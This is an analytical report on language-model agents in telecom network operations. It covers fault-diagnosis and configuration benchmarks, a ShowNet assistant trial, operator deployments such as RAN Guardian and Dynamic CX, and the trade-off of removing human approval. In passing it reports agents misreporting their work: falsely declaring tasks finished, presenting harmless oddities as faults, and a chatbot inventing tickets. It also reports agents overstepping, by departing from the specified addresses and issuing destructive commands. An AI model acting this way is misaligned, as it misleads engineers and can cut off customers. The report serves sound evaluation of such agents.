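Switching the ports back on is the obvious repair, but it can cause a second fault if someone shut them down on purpose, for instance to stop traffic from circling in a loop. Repair is the first step at which an error can hurt customers who had no problem before. Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues (2026), in *FaulT-Bench*, give the example of Meta, where one routing misconfiguration disrupted services worldwide for six hours in 2021.

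After the repair, the agent waits for the routing protocols to settle and repeats the test that failed. If the two ports back each other up and the agent found only one, switching it on restores the connection and the test passes. But the site still has no spare link, so the next failure cuts it off. A thorough check also covers services that worked before the repair, in case the repair broke one.

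Finally, the agent closes the ticket. If the fault persists, people stop looking for it, the customer has to complain again, and the new ticket may not include what was learned from the first. The operator's records show a quick repair that never happened, and an operator that rewards quick closure may teach its agent to close more tickets without fixing the fault. The closed ticket also enters the agent's long-term memory, so when similar symptoms appear, the agent may retrieve the failed repair as a successful one.

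### Naming the cause

CTBench tests the middle of this process, from forming the first hypothesis to naming the cause. Yan and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Huawei, built its 234 tasks from real maintenance cases, with sensitive details removed. Fifteen experts with an average of about 20 years' experience wrote the tasks, and other experts solved each one without seeing the answer. The team started with 359 candidates and kept only those where the task's writer and reviewer agreed.

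In 126 of the tasks, the agent looks for root causes. It has to give the device, the affected part and the type of cause for every fault, and the answer counts only if the whole list is right. In the other 108 tasks, called path restoration, the agent works out the route that traffic takes between two points, hop by hop, but doesn't repair anything. One such route runs from a group of servers in Shenzhen through Beijing to a computer in Shanghai, and the experts listed 33 checks for that task.

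The agents type commands and receive outputs that the researchers recorded from equipment by several makers, including Huawei, Cisco and H3C. Each agent had one attempt per task. The benchmark first appeared in August 2026, but the scores below come from a later revision that includes a model version from September.

| Agent (date of the model version) | Root causes fully right | Expert checks run | Paths fully right | Expert checks run |
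|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex (June 2026) | 47.6% | 51.6% | 88.0% | 55.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code (September 2026) | 34.9% | 26.8% | 32.4% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes Agent (June 2026) | 25.4% | 35.0% | 40.7% | 20.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Hermes Agent (April 2026) | 17.5% | 41.1% | 26.9% | 21.5% |
| Human experts | 81.0% | not reported | 96.3% | not reported |

The human score comes from five experts, who divided the tasks among themselves and spent 40 to 60 minutes on each task. The best agent comes fairly close to them at tracing paths but is far behind at finding root causes. This may be because each hop on a path shows where to look next and the path has a definite end, while no device reading proves that a list of root causes is complete.

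Missing a cause was the most common error. Of GPT-5.5's 66 wrong answers, 28 left out at least one cause, 23 gave the wrong type of cause and 13 named the wrong device or part. In one case, a firewall rule blocked a user, and the user's address was also missing from a router's list of permitted addresses. The agent reported only the firewall rule. If an engineer had fixed only that rule, the user would probably still have been cut off.

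The agents did very badly on switched-off ports like the two on BoardLeaf-01, even though these seem to be the simplest faults in the set. GPT-5.5 got 2 of the 28 tasks with such a fault fully right, and no agent got more than 3. GPT-5.5 usually recognised the type of cause, but the 28 tasks contain 60 switched-off ports in total, and its answers often didn't match the full list of ports for a task.

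GPT-5.5 also did worse when it had to infer the fault from indirect evidence. In 19 tasks, the command that would have shown the fault directly was unavailable. GPT-5.5 solved 7 of these, and 14 once the researchers made the direct evidence available. Sonnet 5.5 solved 14 either way. On tasks with mixed equipment, GPT-5.5 was right 39% of the time, compared with 67% on tasks that involved one maker and one type of device. But these were different tasks, so the mixed-equipment ones may have been harder for other reasons.

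An operator can't assume its agent will match the published score of the model inside it. When Yan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro in three different harnesses, its score ranged from 15% to 21% on root causes and from 15% to 27% on paths. Each harness also solved some tasks that the others missed. Using more computing power didn't reliably improve scores. Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code used about 2.7 million tokens (pieces of text) per root-cause task, while GPT-5.5 in Codex used under half a million.

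All the models except DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran at a medium reasoning setting. Newer models, or the same ones with more time to reason, may well do better.

### A right answer and a sound diagnosis

The columns on expert checks show how much of the necessary evidence each agent gathered. For root causes, GPT-5.5 ran about half of the checks on the experts' lists. It missed checks even when it was right, with at least one missing from 47 of its 60 right answers. It therefore gave a right answer with complete evidence on 13 of the 126 tasks, or about 10%.

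An agent can name the right cause without evidence partly because some faults are much more common than others. In 41 of the 126 tasks, one of the causes is a firewall rule that doesn't permit a user. An agent that reads about a blocked user and finds a firewall on the route can therefore make a good guess before it checks the firewall's rules. In a test, a guess that matches the answer key gets full marks.

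To diagnose a fault soundly, an agent has to observe the fault itself, such as the configuration line that shuts down the port, and explain how it causes the symptom. The agent also has to rule out other possibilities, including a second fault that would keep the service down after the first is repaired.

The difference matters because an operator doesn't know the correct answer in advance. If an agent is right half the time and gives no evidence, the engineer approving the repair can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and must either repeat the investigation or approve the repair unchecked. With the evidence attached, the engineer can confirm the line of configuration that the diagnosis depends on in a minute or so. Software that checks the agent's proposals in place of an engineer needs that evidence just as much.

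The evidence score also has weaknesses. It counts a check only if the agent ran the exact command on the exact device. The researchers removed other commands that would have shown the same thing, so this rule doesn't penalize an agent for getting the same reading another way. But the experts may have listed more checks than an answer requires. That seems likely for paths, where 93 of GPT-5.5's 95 right answers were incomplete by this measure. The score also doesn't measure whether the agent used what it read. Evidence scores for the human experts would help settle how much evidence is enough, but Yan and colleagues report only the experts' answers.

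### When the ticket is wrong

Every root-cause task in CTBench contains a fault. Tseng and colleagues at the University of Sydney tested agents on both faulty and healthy networks. They wrote 200 scenarios for eight emulated networks, each with 4 to 32 virtual devices running real routing software, so commands have real effects. The ticket correctly describes a fault in 80 scenarios, blames the wrong device in 24, and gives the wrong cause in another 24. In the remaining 72, the ticket reports a fault but the network is healthy.

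Three agents worked with the same 22 tools and a limit of 20 turns. Claude Code and SADE, a research agent that adds troubleshooting playbooks, both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The third agent, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, ran on GPT-5. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1, with partial credit.

When a fault existed, the agents averaged 0.93 with accurate tickets, 0.96 when the ticket named the wrong device and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. The repairs they proposed scored between 0.90 and 0.95. Misleading tickets did little harm because the agents found the traces that a real fault leaves and rejected the ticket's explanation.

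FaulT-Bench's results look far better than CTBench's, even though it tested older models. Test design probably explains much of the gap. FaulT-Bench puts a fault into a small network that runs one family of software, and an incomplete answer still earns points. In CTBench, nearly half of the root-cause tasks have two or more causes, and an agent that misses one fails the task.

The agents often reported faults on the healthy networks. With the standard tickets, Claude Code reported one in 11% of the runs in which it gave an answer, the GPT-5 agent in 16% and SADE in 24%. In those runs, the agents usually established that the symptom in the ticket wasn't present, but kept looking until they found a harmless oddity and presented it as the cause. The playbooks that help SADE find real faults also seem to give it more oddities to report.

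Tseng and colleagues then rewrote the 72 false tickets in other styles and left the networks unchanged.

| How the false ticket reads | All agents | SADE | Claude Code | GPT-5 agent | Runs without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% | 24% | 11% | 16% | 5% |
| Non-technical, sure of the cause | 16% | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| Non-technical, gives no cause | 31% | 32% | 20% | 39% | 11% |
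| Non-technical, unsure of the cause | 35% | 28% | 51% | 32% | 19% |
| Unsure, with no names or addresses | 47% | 34% | 74% | 45% | 22% |

The agents' percentages are the share of answered runs in which they reported a fault that didn't exist. Surprisingly, a confident user did not raise this share. When a user firmly blames a particular router port, the agent can test that claim and reject it, but a message that "something" is wrong contains no specific claim to reject.

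How much this matters depends on how many tickets are false. Suppose 30 of every 100 tickets concern a healthy network, and the agent finds a fault in each of the other 70. If it also reports a fault for 17% of the healthy networks, about 5 of its 75 diagnoses are false, or one in 15. At 47%, about 14 of 84 are false, or one in six. The real share of false tickets is unknown because the researchers wrote the tickets themselves. Tickets that software generates from alarms normally name devices and ports, so they should cause less trouble than vague customer complaints.

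Tseng and colleagues didn't grade repairs on healthy networks, so their results don't show how often an agent acting alone on a false diagnosis would have done damage.

### Making the change

Most repairs that an agent can make remotely are configuration changes. *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can carry out such changes on emulated networks with several routers. Its 480 tasks came from 96 templates based on vendor manuals, tutorials and lab exercises, each with five versions that used different addresses and settings. The agent had up to 20 turns per task to read configurations, apply commands, run diagnostics, wait, and declare the job finished. Hidden tests then checked how the network behaved, for example which route it chose for a given address.

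Four models attempted the tasks with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it acts, for a total of 3,840 runs. The share of tasks passed ranged from 4.6% for Qwen3-8B, a small model, to 85.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April 2026, both without thinking. Thinking raised the pass rate of the mid-sized Qwen3-32B from 23% to 42%. It lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to 74%, partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave up on some tasks without trying any changes.

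The agents also sometimes declared a task finished when it wasn't. With thinking turned off, DeepSeek-V4-Pro was wrong about 4% of the times it declared a task finished. Qwen3-32B, with thinking turned on, was wrong about half the time. In about 12% of its runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept working until it ran out of turns, even though the network already passed every test.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failures into four patterns:

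- Missing knowledge. An agent that had to summarise routes in one routing protocol used a workaround from other protocols, although the right protocol has its own command for this. The workaround also disturbed settings that the task needed.
- Unproductive hesitation. An agent kept rereading the state of its connections and never finished setting them up.
- Giving up early. An agent sent several actions at once, got an error because the interface accepts one at a time, and declared the job finished with nothing configured.
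- Departing from the specification. An agent replaced the addresses in the task with a numbering plan of its own.

On a live network, the invented addresses would worry an engineer most, because the devices accept every command and the result is internally consistent. The error shows up only when the addresses are compared with those used in the rest of the network.

Even a successful run can put the network in a harmful state along the way. In one run, an agent had to set three routing preferences. Its command for the third replaced the rule for the first without warning, because the router keeps only one such rule per port and direction. The agent discovered the loss when it rechecked the first preference, and would have missed it if it had tested only its latest change. It then restored the rule and solved the third problem on another router.

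Similarly, the hidden tests check for unwanted effects only where the task explicitly forbids them, so a change can pass and still break something outside the task. The 85.2% is therefore an upper limit on how often the best agent did the job without side effects.

*NetAgentBench* (Twabi, Ding and Kondo, April 2026) reports much lower scores. It tested four models on five configuration and repair tasks, allowing up to 100 turns and 30 minutes per attempt. Across 300 runs, GPT-5 met every requirement in 24% of its attempts, and the other three models did so in 5% to 12%. GPT-5 succeeded in 60% of attempts at a basic routing task, but in only 13% at the intermediate level and 17% at the expert level. The intermediate tasks use a protocol in which each step depends on the one before, so an early error breaks every later step.

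Between 21% and 39% of each model's runs ended in what Twabi and colleagues call a meltdown. Signs of one include repeating the same command four times, issuing three destructive commands within a span of five, or submitting a nearly empty solution. Some agents undid their own partly correct work. The definition is rather broad, since it also counts ten diagnostic commands in a row, which a careful engineer might well run. The rates aren't a safety ranking, because GPT-5 had the highest rate as a result of attempting more, and Llama 3.3 had the lowest because it stopped after fewer than four turns on average.

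This benchmark runs the agent's commands a second time on the finished network, which is useful because automated systems often reapply a configuration, and a sequence that worked once can do harm when repeated. For example, an agent might silence a routing protocol on all ports and then re-enable it on the one it needs. This is harmless on a new router but can briefly break a working router's connection to a neighbour.

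The gap between 24% and 85% can't be attributed to the models alone, because the two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks with different tools. The lower figure also comes from only five tasks, so one unusually hard task can lower the score a lot. The higher figure comes from a much broader set of tasks and a newer model, so it is probably the better guide to what agents could do in 2026, at least for well-specified jobs on small networks.

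### What replayed and emulated networks leave out

CTBench gives the agent recorded outputs, so the agent can't repair anything and the test omits the last three steps of the incident, from repair to closure. The recordings also limit the investigation, because the agent gets a "permission denied" message if it tries a valid command that the researchers didn't record. The emulated networks respond to changes, and their routing protocols behave realistically. But they are small and carry no customer traffic, so a repair can't overload a link that thousands of people depend on. Liu and colleagues also leave out rollback and networks that mix equipment from several makers.

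All four benchmarks test agents on routers, switches, firewalls and similar equipment, which matches a mobile operator's transport network fairly well. None tests an agent on the radio access network (RAN), which is the larger omission for a mobile operator. When a cell drops calls because of interference or unusual weather, there may be no configuration error to find. The benchmarks also start from a written task or ticket, so they don't test how well an agent groups a flood of alarms.

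The scoring also doesn't distinguish an agent that fails by changing nothing from one that fails by cutting off half the network. That difference matters on a live network, where an operator would accept a lower success rate in exchange for fewer destructive failures. Twabi and colleagues come closest to measuring it by counting destructive commands, but they don't estimate how many users each command would have affected.

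Some of these differences put the tested agents at a disadvantage. An operator can give its agent years of past tickets, an up-to-date map of the network and procedures for common faults, but the agents in CTBench had only the task description and the devices' replies.

### An assistant on a working network

In *How Helpful is LLM Assistance in Network Operations?*, Nakamura and Eguchi (2026) studied ShowNet, the real but temporary demonstration network of the Interop Tokyo trade fair. In 2025 it had about 700 devices and provided internet access to exhibitors and visitors. From 31 May to 13 June that year, 105 engineers could use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 while they built and ran the network. The chatbot could search design documents, read trouble tickets and run commands on routers and switches. To avoid disrupting the network, the researchers disabled the software's ability to change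 device settings.

The engineers rated 389 of the chatbot's 4,007 responses, and 68.1% of the ratings were positive. The share was highest for checking the status of equipment, at 77%. For troubleshooting, it was 58.7% of 46 ratings. The chatbot ran 1,427 commands, and 14.9% of them failed because of syntax errors. It had trouble with requests that needed two steps, such as finding the links that use a certain protocol and then checking a setting on each of them. Once, when an engineer asked for an organisation's tickets, the chatbot invented every ticket it listed.

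These figures are for a model from early 2025, and current models would probably do better. They measure whether engineers found an answer helpful, which isn't quite the same as whether it was correct. Engineers rated only about one response in ten and chose which ones to rate, so the true share of helpful answers could be higher or lower.

Still, the study shows that the acceptable error rate depends heavily on whether an engineer or the agent acts on the answers. An assistant whose answers fail a third of the time can be worth having when an engineer reads each one and discards the bad ones. The engineer who asked about the tickets could find out that they didn't exist, but an agent with permission to act alone might have tried to close or reassign them.

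### Strong evidence for diagnosis, thin evidence for repair

The researchers at ShowNet let a language model read a working network but not change it, and most agents in published research have the same limit. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on agents for networks and cloud services up to 28 August 2026. It identifies 13 systems that researchers had evaluated on operational tasks, eight of which only read and analyse. The evidence for seven of those eight comes from production systems or an early live prototype.

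The other five systems can propose changes or carry out limited ones. The evidence for one comes from an operational case, and the evidence for the other four comes from testbeds and similar controlled settings. No study tested a system on the whole sequence of proposing a change, having it independently checked, executing it and rolling it back. No study independently assessed whether rollback works, either.

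Bilal and colleagues call this a capability–assurance gap, meaning that the evidence is comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis but gets thinner as agents gain the power to change things. They propose an "assurance contract" that ties each level of authority to specific evidence and safeguards. Thirteen systems are too few for precise conclusions about the field, and the review notes that companies describe some of their agents only in engineering or product documents, or not at all. An operator may therefore have tested the whole sequence privately. But the published research contains no estimate of how often an agent's wrong repair would get through the checks, or how often rollback would undo it. An operator needs both numbers to judge the risk of dropping human approval.

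## What have operators let agents do on live networks, and what did they gain?

Some operators already let agents change live networks without a person approving each step, so they may have unpublished error rates that are missing from the research literature. They mostly publish counts of actions and claims of time saved. The best-documented system is RAN Guardian, which Deutsche Telekom uses in Germany to prepare its mobile network for crowds. Most of the results come from a company press release, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience with Agentic* (Geelen, 2026), and an earlier statement by Geelen describes how the system works.

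### How RAN Guardian prepares for a crowd

Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, a system of several agents built on Google's Gemini models, checks before each large event how many people are coming and whether the network needs more capacity. A street parade, for example, brings thousands of extra phones into a few cells. Staff used to do these checks, according to Rodrigo Diehl, who heads the company's German business, in Deutsche Telekom's *Medienbriefing KI-Agenten*, a press briefing from September 2026. Deutsche Telekom (2025) announced on 13 November that the system was live. Getting there from the first concept took nine months, according to Deutsche Telekom's *Scaling Agentic AI for Self-Healing, Autonomous Networks* (2026).

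The first agent continuously searches public sources, such as online directories and social media, for upcoming events in Germany. It estimates each event's attendance, works out its location, sorts it by type and verifies the information. A second agent compares the expected traffic with the capacity of nearby antennas. During the event, it monitors the main network measurements, detects high load and recommends a remedy. A third agent applies the remedy, for example by reallocating network resources or changing a configuration, and records the action and its outcome to help with later events. Geelen doesn't name the settings involved, so a configuration change could range from adjusting a handover offset to adding a carrier.

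The second agent's recommendation goes to another agent, and no engineer has to approve it, so RAN Guardian makes at least some changes on its own. Diehl described the whole workflow as automated, although an employee designed and built it. Deutsche Telekom's *RAN Guardian Agent* (2025), a pre-launch factsheet, describes a system that "recommends or autonomously implements" corrective actions, so staff may still decide on some of them.

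In TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native* (2025), Ahmed Hafez, who is responsible for network strategy at Deutsche Telekom, explained how the company limits the risk from its agents in general. An agent can choose only from a finite list of actions that the operator considers safe, and it logs its actions and their results. People review the results and can stop the agent at any point, but Hafez was happy to leave most decisions to the agents.

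Under this arrangement, engineers approve a type of action once, and the agent decides when and where to use it. Whether that is safe depends on the conditions attached to each action. For example, a 5 dB handover offset might be harmless when the neighbouring cell is nearly empty but harmful when it is nearly full. Deutsche Telekom has described the principle but does not list the approved actions or their conditions.

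### What RAN Guardian achieved

In its first month, RAN Guardian triggered more than 100 corrective actions at Christmas markets. Geelen also reports that the time needed to manage a major event fell from hours to around a minute. After the German launch, Deutsche Telekom began extending the system to its other European companies, starting with the Czech Republic and Croatia.

The figures for the 2026 Carnival season are more informative because they include the sites that needed no change. The system identified about 130 events and parades, each with more than 10,000 expected participants, and the 611 mobile sites that served them. It checked all 611 sites in advance and monitored most live. Only five sites, or 0.8%, reached peak load, and RAN Guardian adjusted them during the events.

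For the other 606 sites, the agents' job was to confirm that nothing needed changing, so most of the gain at Carnival was probably in staff time. If the old check took one person an hour per event, 130 events would have taken 130 hours, or more than three working weeks. At one minute per event, the checks would take a little over two hours.

That calculation uses an hour as the starting time because the two announcements differ. At launch, Geelen wrote that processes that had taken roughly an hour now took a few minutes. In the later release, the drop is from "hours" to "around a minute". Cutting an hour to three minutes is a 95% reduction, and cutting two hours to one minute is a reduction of more than 99%, so the percentage doesn't show which version is right. Geelen doesn't explain in either statement which steps the time covers, or whether it includes time spent waiting for a colleague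 as well as working time.

It's also unclear what people at the parades gained. The release includes no download speeds, dropped-call rates or complaint numbers for the five sites, and no comparison with busy sites that the agents left alone. The five sites might have handled the traffic without the adjustment, or stayed slow after it.

### MINDR and the rest of the network

A video can also stall because of a fault in the transport or core network, which RAN Guardian doesn't cover. In early 2026 Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud announced a successor that does, called MINDR (Multi-Agentic Intelligent Network Diagnostics & Remediation). It starts from the service a customer uses and combines signals from the RAN, transport and core to find what is degrading that service.

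Deutsche Telekom's factsheet *MINDR* describes a central orchestrator that coordinates specialised agents. Some collect data, others look for connections between events in different parts of the network, and several jointly assess each suspected root cause to reduce false positives. This could help with the weakness seen in tests on healthy networks, where agents presented harmless oddities as faults. But agents that run on the same family of models may make the same mistakes, and the factsheet has no accuracy figures.

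MINDR's agents "recommend or initiate corrective actions where appropriate", which could mean anything from advising an engineer to acting alone. The difference matters more for MINDR than for RAN Guardian, because a wrong change in the core network can affect customers across the country.

It is unclear whether Deutsche Telekom has put MINDR into production. At the time of the announcement, the company had tested the system and planned the first production releases for later in 2026. In a March interview, RCR Wireless News' *Deutsche Telekom puts AI focus on customer services, network operations*, the company's Arash Ashouriha said that new capabilities would follow every six to nine months. TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR* (2026) called MINDR a major step "if it works as promised". Ashouriha presented MINDR to investors on 5 October, but the agenda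 of Deutsche Telekom's *AI Investor Day* (2026) doesn't indicate whether it was in live use.

Two weeks later, *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) still described network-wide autonomy as a goal. Deutsche Telekom, which has the best-known autonomous agent, plans to drop human approval for some changes but keep it for critical ones.

### T-Mobile's 11,000 changes

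Deutsche Telekom's American subsidiary, T-Mobile US, runs a similar system called Dynamic CX. Its chief network officer, Ankur Kapoor, described it in Fierce Network's *T-Mobile claims Level 4.5 autonomy with new AI-powered Dynamic CX* (2026). Kapoor's team searched public databases, schedules and online activity and found more than 40,000 US events in 2026, from World Cup matches to high school graduations. Dynamic CX prepares the network for each event and keeps adjusting it as the crowd moves.

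RAN Guardian had identified 237,000 events for 2026, about six times the other company's count, in a country with roughly a quarter of the population. The two companies evidently count different things as events, so neither number is very useful for measuring performance.

T-Mobile's *How T‑Mobile Built a Network Ready for One of the Largest Live* (2026) reports that Dynamic CX made more than 11,000 automated changes at 12 fan events outside the stadiums during the World Cup. Tomás (2026), in *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience*, gives the same number for 12 cities, but T-Mobile's own count is for events. That averages over 900 changes per event, or about one every 40 seconds if each event lasted ten hours. T-Mobile's engineers monitored performance during the events but could hardly have reviewed every change, so Dynamic CX acts alone. It can also override a separate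 energy-saving program that would otherwise put equipment to sleep at night.

T-Mobile doesn't mention a language model in its account of Dynamic CX. The platform works alongside the company's self-organizing network functions, and much of the adjustment may be conventional optimisation. The 11,000 changes show how much T-Mobile is willing to automate, but they may be weak evidence about language-model agents.

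Kapoor rates the system at Level 4.5 on the TM Forum scale, although the scale has no half levels. Kapoor says the system now captures more than 95% of events and would call it Level 5 at 99%. T-Mobile could measure that share only against a complete list of events, and it wouldn't need to search for events if it had one. The levels also depend on who makes the decisions, which adding more events to the calendar wouldn't change.

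The most impressive figures come from a basketball game at Madison Square Garden on 10 June, where Kapoor reported 58% more throughput and 21% more connected users than in "prior comparable scenarios". T-Mobile chose both the game and the comparison. A June game falls in the playoffs, when the crowd may use its phones more, so the higher traffic may reflect demand as well as better service. T-Mobile had also tested the system at about 380 events in May. Kapoor called those results extremely positive but gave no detail except that more customers connected.

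T-Mobile's World Cup figures are just as hard to attribute to the software. Average download speeds in the stadiums exceeded 300 Mbps, but the 11,000 changes happened at fan events elsewhere. The company had also expanded capacity in 57 locations and brought in portable base stations. When it launched Dynamic CX in June, T-Mobile (2026) cited an independent analysis by the measurement company Opensignal, in which its network did well in the host cities. That analysis covered February to May, so it mainly shows that the network was already good before the launch.

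### China Mobile's small and large models

China Mobile gave its agents less authority, at least in late 2024, when CCS Insight's *Agentic AI Is Starting to Improve Telecom Network Stability and Efficiency* described them. Its operations unit used small models for about 80% of tasks and a large model from Huawei for tasks they couldn't handle. The large model has tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The small ones have hundreds of millions, so they cost less to run, but each can do only a narrow job. This approach depends on recognising when a task is too hard for a small model, because otherwise the small model gives a weak answer that isn't checked.

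Huawei offers one agent for complaints and another, AssurSpirit, for faults. AssurSpirit groups alarms with the same underlying cause, compares them with typical fault scenarios, and suggests a solution. Technicians can work with the system through the business version of WeChat. In this account, AssurSpirit only makes recommendations, though China Mobile may have delegated more to it since then.

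Huawei claims that the AssurSpirit agent can handle 90% of alarms with 90% accuracy and cut the time to analyse each one from 90 minutes to 10. Suppose staff would need 1,500 hours to analyse 1,000 alarms separately. The agent handles 900 in 150 hours but gets 90 wrong. If engineers recognise those errors at once, redoing the analyses takes 135 hours, and the 100 alarms the agent can't handle take another 150. The total is 435 hours, which saves 71% of the staff's original time, compared with the 89% reduction claimed per alarm. If engineers don't recognise the wrong answers, they will save more time at first but then repair the wrong things.

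Huawei claims that the time spent on each complaint ticket falls from more than 14 hours to five, and says that a network with 270 tickets a month would save the equivalent of 18 skilled staff. The arithmetic is plausible, since saving nine hours on each ticket would free 2,430 hours a month, or 135 for each of the 18 staff. But this is a supplier's projection for a hypothetical network, and CCS Insight doesn't report whether China Mobile achieved it.

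### Who measured the gains, and what about the errors?

| System | Degree of authority | Main reported gain | Compared with | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAN Guardian | Acts alone on some changes | Event handling in about a minute | "Hours", or about one hour | Deutsche Telekom |
| MINDR | Recommends or acts | None yet | None | None |
| Dynamic CX | Acts alone | 58% more throughput at one game | "Prior comparable scenarios" | T-Mobile |
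| AssurSpirit at China Mobile | Recommends | Alarm analysis in 10 minutes | 90 minutes | Huawei |

Companies that run or sell the systems reported every gain in the table, and they chose which results to publish. None of the figures comes from a controlled comparison. The time savings are still plausible, because software can search event listings and read site counters far faster than people can.

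Deutsche Telekom and T-Mobile also don't say in these announcements how many actions were wrong or reversed. Huawei's 90% accuracy figure implies an error rate, but it covers diagnoses that a person can still reject. Deutsche Telekom should be able to count RAN Guardian's wrong or reversed actions, since the system records each action and its outcome.

Most reversals at events are probably planned, because a setting that suits a Christmas market has to go back to normal when the market closes. A useful count would include only the reversals that staff or software made early because the changes had made something worse.

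Even a perfect record would leave room for doubt at RAN Guardian's scale. If an agent takes $n$ independent actions and all of them turn out well, the highest failure rate $p$ that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so } p \approx \frac{3}{n} \text{ for large } n$$

Even if 100 actions all succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3%. For the five Carnival sites, it could be as high as 45%. T-Mobile's 11,000 changes could lower that limit to about 0.03%, but only if someone had checked the effect of each one. If 1% of them were wrong, T-Mobile would have had 110 bad changes, or about nine per event, and customers might not have noticed most of them.

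Also, none of the announced savings subtracts the cost of the language models or of the staff who review what the agents did. In *Agents of change*, a report for TM Forum, Bushaus and Taaffe (2025) warn that agents could make operators' costs soar, because suppliers charge for language models by the amount of text they process.

### How typical these deployments are

RAN Guardian and Dynamic CX are unusual. The consultancy STL Partners collected 64 major announcements and demonstrations of agents from the industry's main trade fair in March 2026. In *Agentic AI in telecoms*, Cameron (2026) concludes from them that agents have begun to enter operations only in areas such as billing and field maintenance, which don't depend on real-time network data. The collection included some live deployments in network operations, but networks featured more heavily among the trials and emerging technologies.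 Companies show their successes at trade fairs, so the sample probably overstates the industry's progress.

An operator can have many agents and still give them little autonomy in the network. Cameron mentions reports of more than 400 agents at AT&T and more than 2,000 internal ones at SK Telecom, but these counts cover the whole business, so an agent that summarises documents counts the same as one that reconfigures a cell.

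Operators have adopted agents faster in customer service than on their networks. Bushaus and Taaffe cite a 2025 IBM survey of 106 telecom executives, in which 44% reported using agents in customer-facing systems. A wrong refund affects one account, which may help explain why operators are more comfortable with agents in customer service.

Surveys of autonomy levels put most operators between Levels 2 and 3. In August 2026 the operators' alliance NGMN published a report on how agents could take them to Level 4. In an analysis of that report for ABI Research, *Agentic AI Could Enable Level 4 Autonomy*, Moreno (2026) notes that operators have already automated radio optimisation, fault management and energy saving, but separately in each part of the network. Moreno recommends using early deployments to find out where human approval is still needed, which suggests that the industry hasn't settled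 the question.

Some projects haven't reached live networks. Telefónica Deutschland has used agents to draw up advanced network slices, but only in a proof of concept with the software supplier Blue Planet (Telecompaper, *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing*).

### Why some operators hold back

Nektaria Efthymiou, BT's director for network platforms and security, told Bushaus and Taaffe that the British operator must solve several problems before it is ready to use agents at scale, because agents are software that makes decisions. Efthymiou wants guardrails and security policies in place first, since the AI now sits "in the heart of the network" rather than on top of it. BT is starting with orchestration, in which an operator states the result it wants and software arranges the services to deliver it.

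Philippe Ensarguet, Orange's vice president for software engineering, raised a more basic objection in 2025. He argued that agents need working automation, which needs good data, which in turn needs modern infrastructure. Only 15% to 20% of Orange's network functions were then "cloud native", meaning built to run as flexible software on shared computers.

By September 2026, Ensarguet was describing a path in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) in which agents would first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within set boundaries, and eventually coordinate work across the whole network. At each step, the operator has to earn trust and show that the agent is worth having. The order is sensible, but a good record at one step is only partial evidence that an agent is ready for the next. While an agent only recommends, engineers filter out its bad ideas, so the network's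 performance will overstate the quality of the agent's judgement. To correct for this, Orange would have to record how often its engineers reject recommendations, and why.

In TM Forum's survey on obstacles to AI at telecom companies, 33% of respondents named a lack of skills and 29% named cost. Jie Zhang, a researcher at China Unicom, says access to good data and language models' tendency to hallucinate are among the first problems to solve before agents can run in production at scale.

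Andy Corston-Petrie, who leads BT's research on service orchestration, expects that the company could end up with many agents working together. BT is still exploring how much autonomy to give each one and whether it needs another agent to supervise them.

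## Why does removing the approval step bring both the gain and the risk?

Staff spend time approving every change, but approval is useful only for the few that are wrong. An operator that removes this step saves time on thousands of good changes but loses its last chance to stop a bad one before it reaches customers. Whether this is a good trade depends more on how much of the network one mistake can affect than on how often the agent is wrong.

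### What approval costs

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 single-cell changes a week and an engineer needs five minutes to check each one. In this hypothetical case, the checks would take about 833 hours a week, which is full-time work for 21 people. T-Mobile's network made 11,000 automated changes across 12 World Cup fan events. At five minutes each, checking them would have taken about 76 hours per event. If each event lasted ten hours, nearly eight engineers would have had to check changes without a break.

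The wait can cost more than the work. A five-minute check may sit in a queue for an hour, and by then the crowd that needed the extra capacity may have gone home. With repairs, customers are without service while the agent waits. If 100 of the 10,000 weekly changes would restore a cell that is already down, and each waits ten minutes for an approver, the delay adds 1,000 cell-minutes of lost service. (A cell-minute is one cell out of service for one minute.)

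### What approval buys

Suppose 0.1% of the changes, or ten a week, are wrong, and each wrong change takes one cell out of service for 15 minutes. The total loss is 150 cell-minutes, much less than the 1,000 lost by waiting. If engineers catch eight of the ten errors, each catch takes about 104 hours of checking and saves 15 minutes of service on one cell, which few operators would pay for.

Now suppose the agent makes one wrong change that applies to 1,000 cells, such as a new default for handovers. After 15 minutes the loss is 15,000 cell-minutes, a hundred times the loss from the ten separate errors combined.

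The expected saving from checking a change is

$$c \cdot p \cdot n \cdot t$$

where $p$ is the chance that the change is wrong, $c$ is the chance that the engineer catches it if it is, $n$ is the number of cells it would take down (the blast radius) and $t$ is how long they would stay down. With $c = 0.8$, $p = 0.001$ and $t = 15$ minutes, checking a one-cell change saves 0.012 cell-minutes on average. Checking the 1,000-cell change saves 12. The error rate is the same in both cases, but the second check is worth a thousand times as much.

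The operator can see how much of the network a single command could affect before it runs, but correlated errors are harder to spot. An agent might change 1,000 cells one at a time, and each change would look small. But if the agent has the sign of the handover offset backwards, all 1,000 changes are wrong for the same reason.

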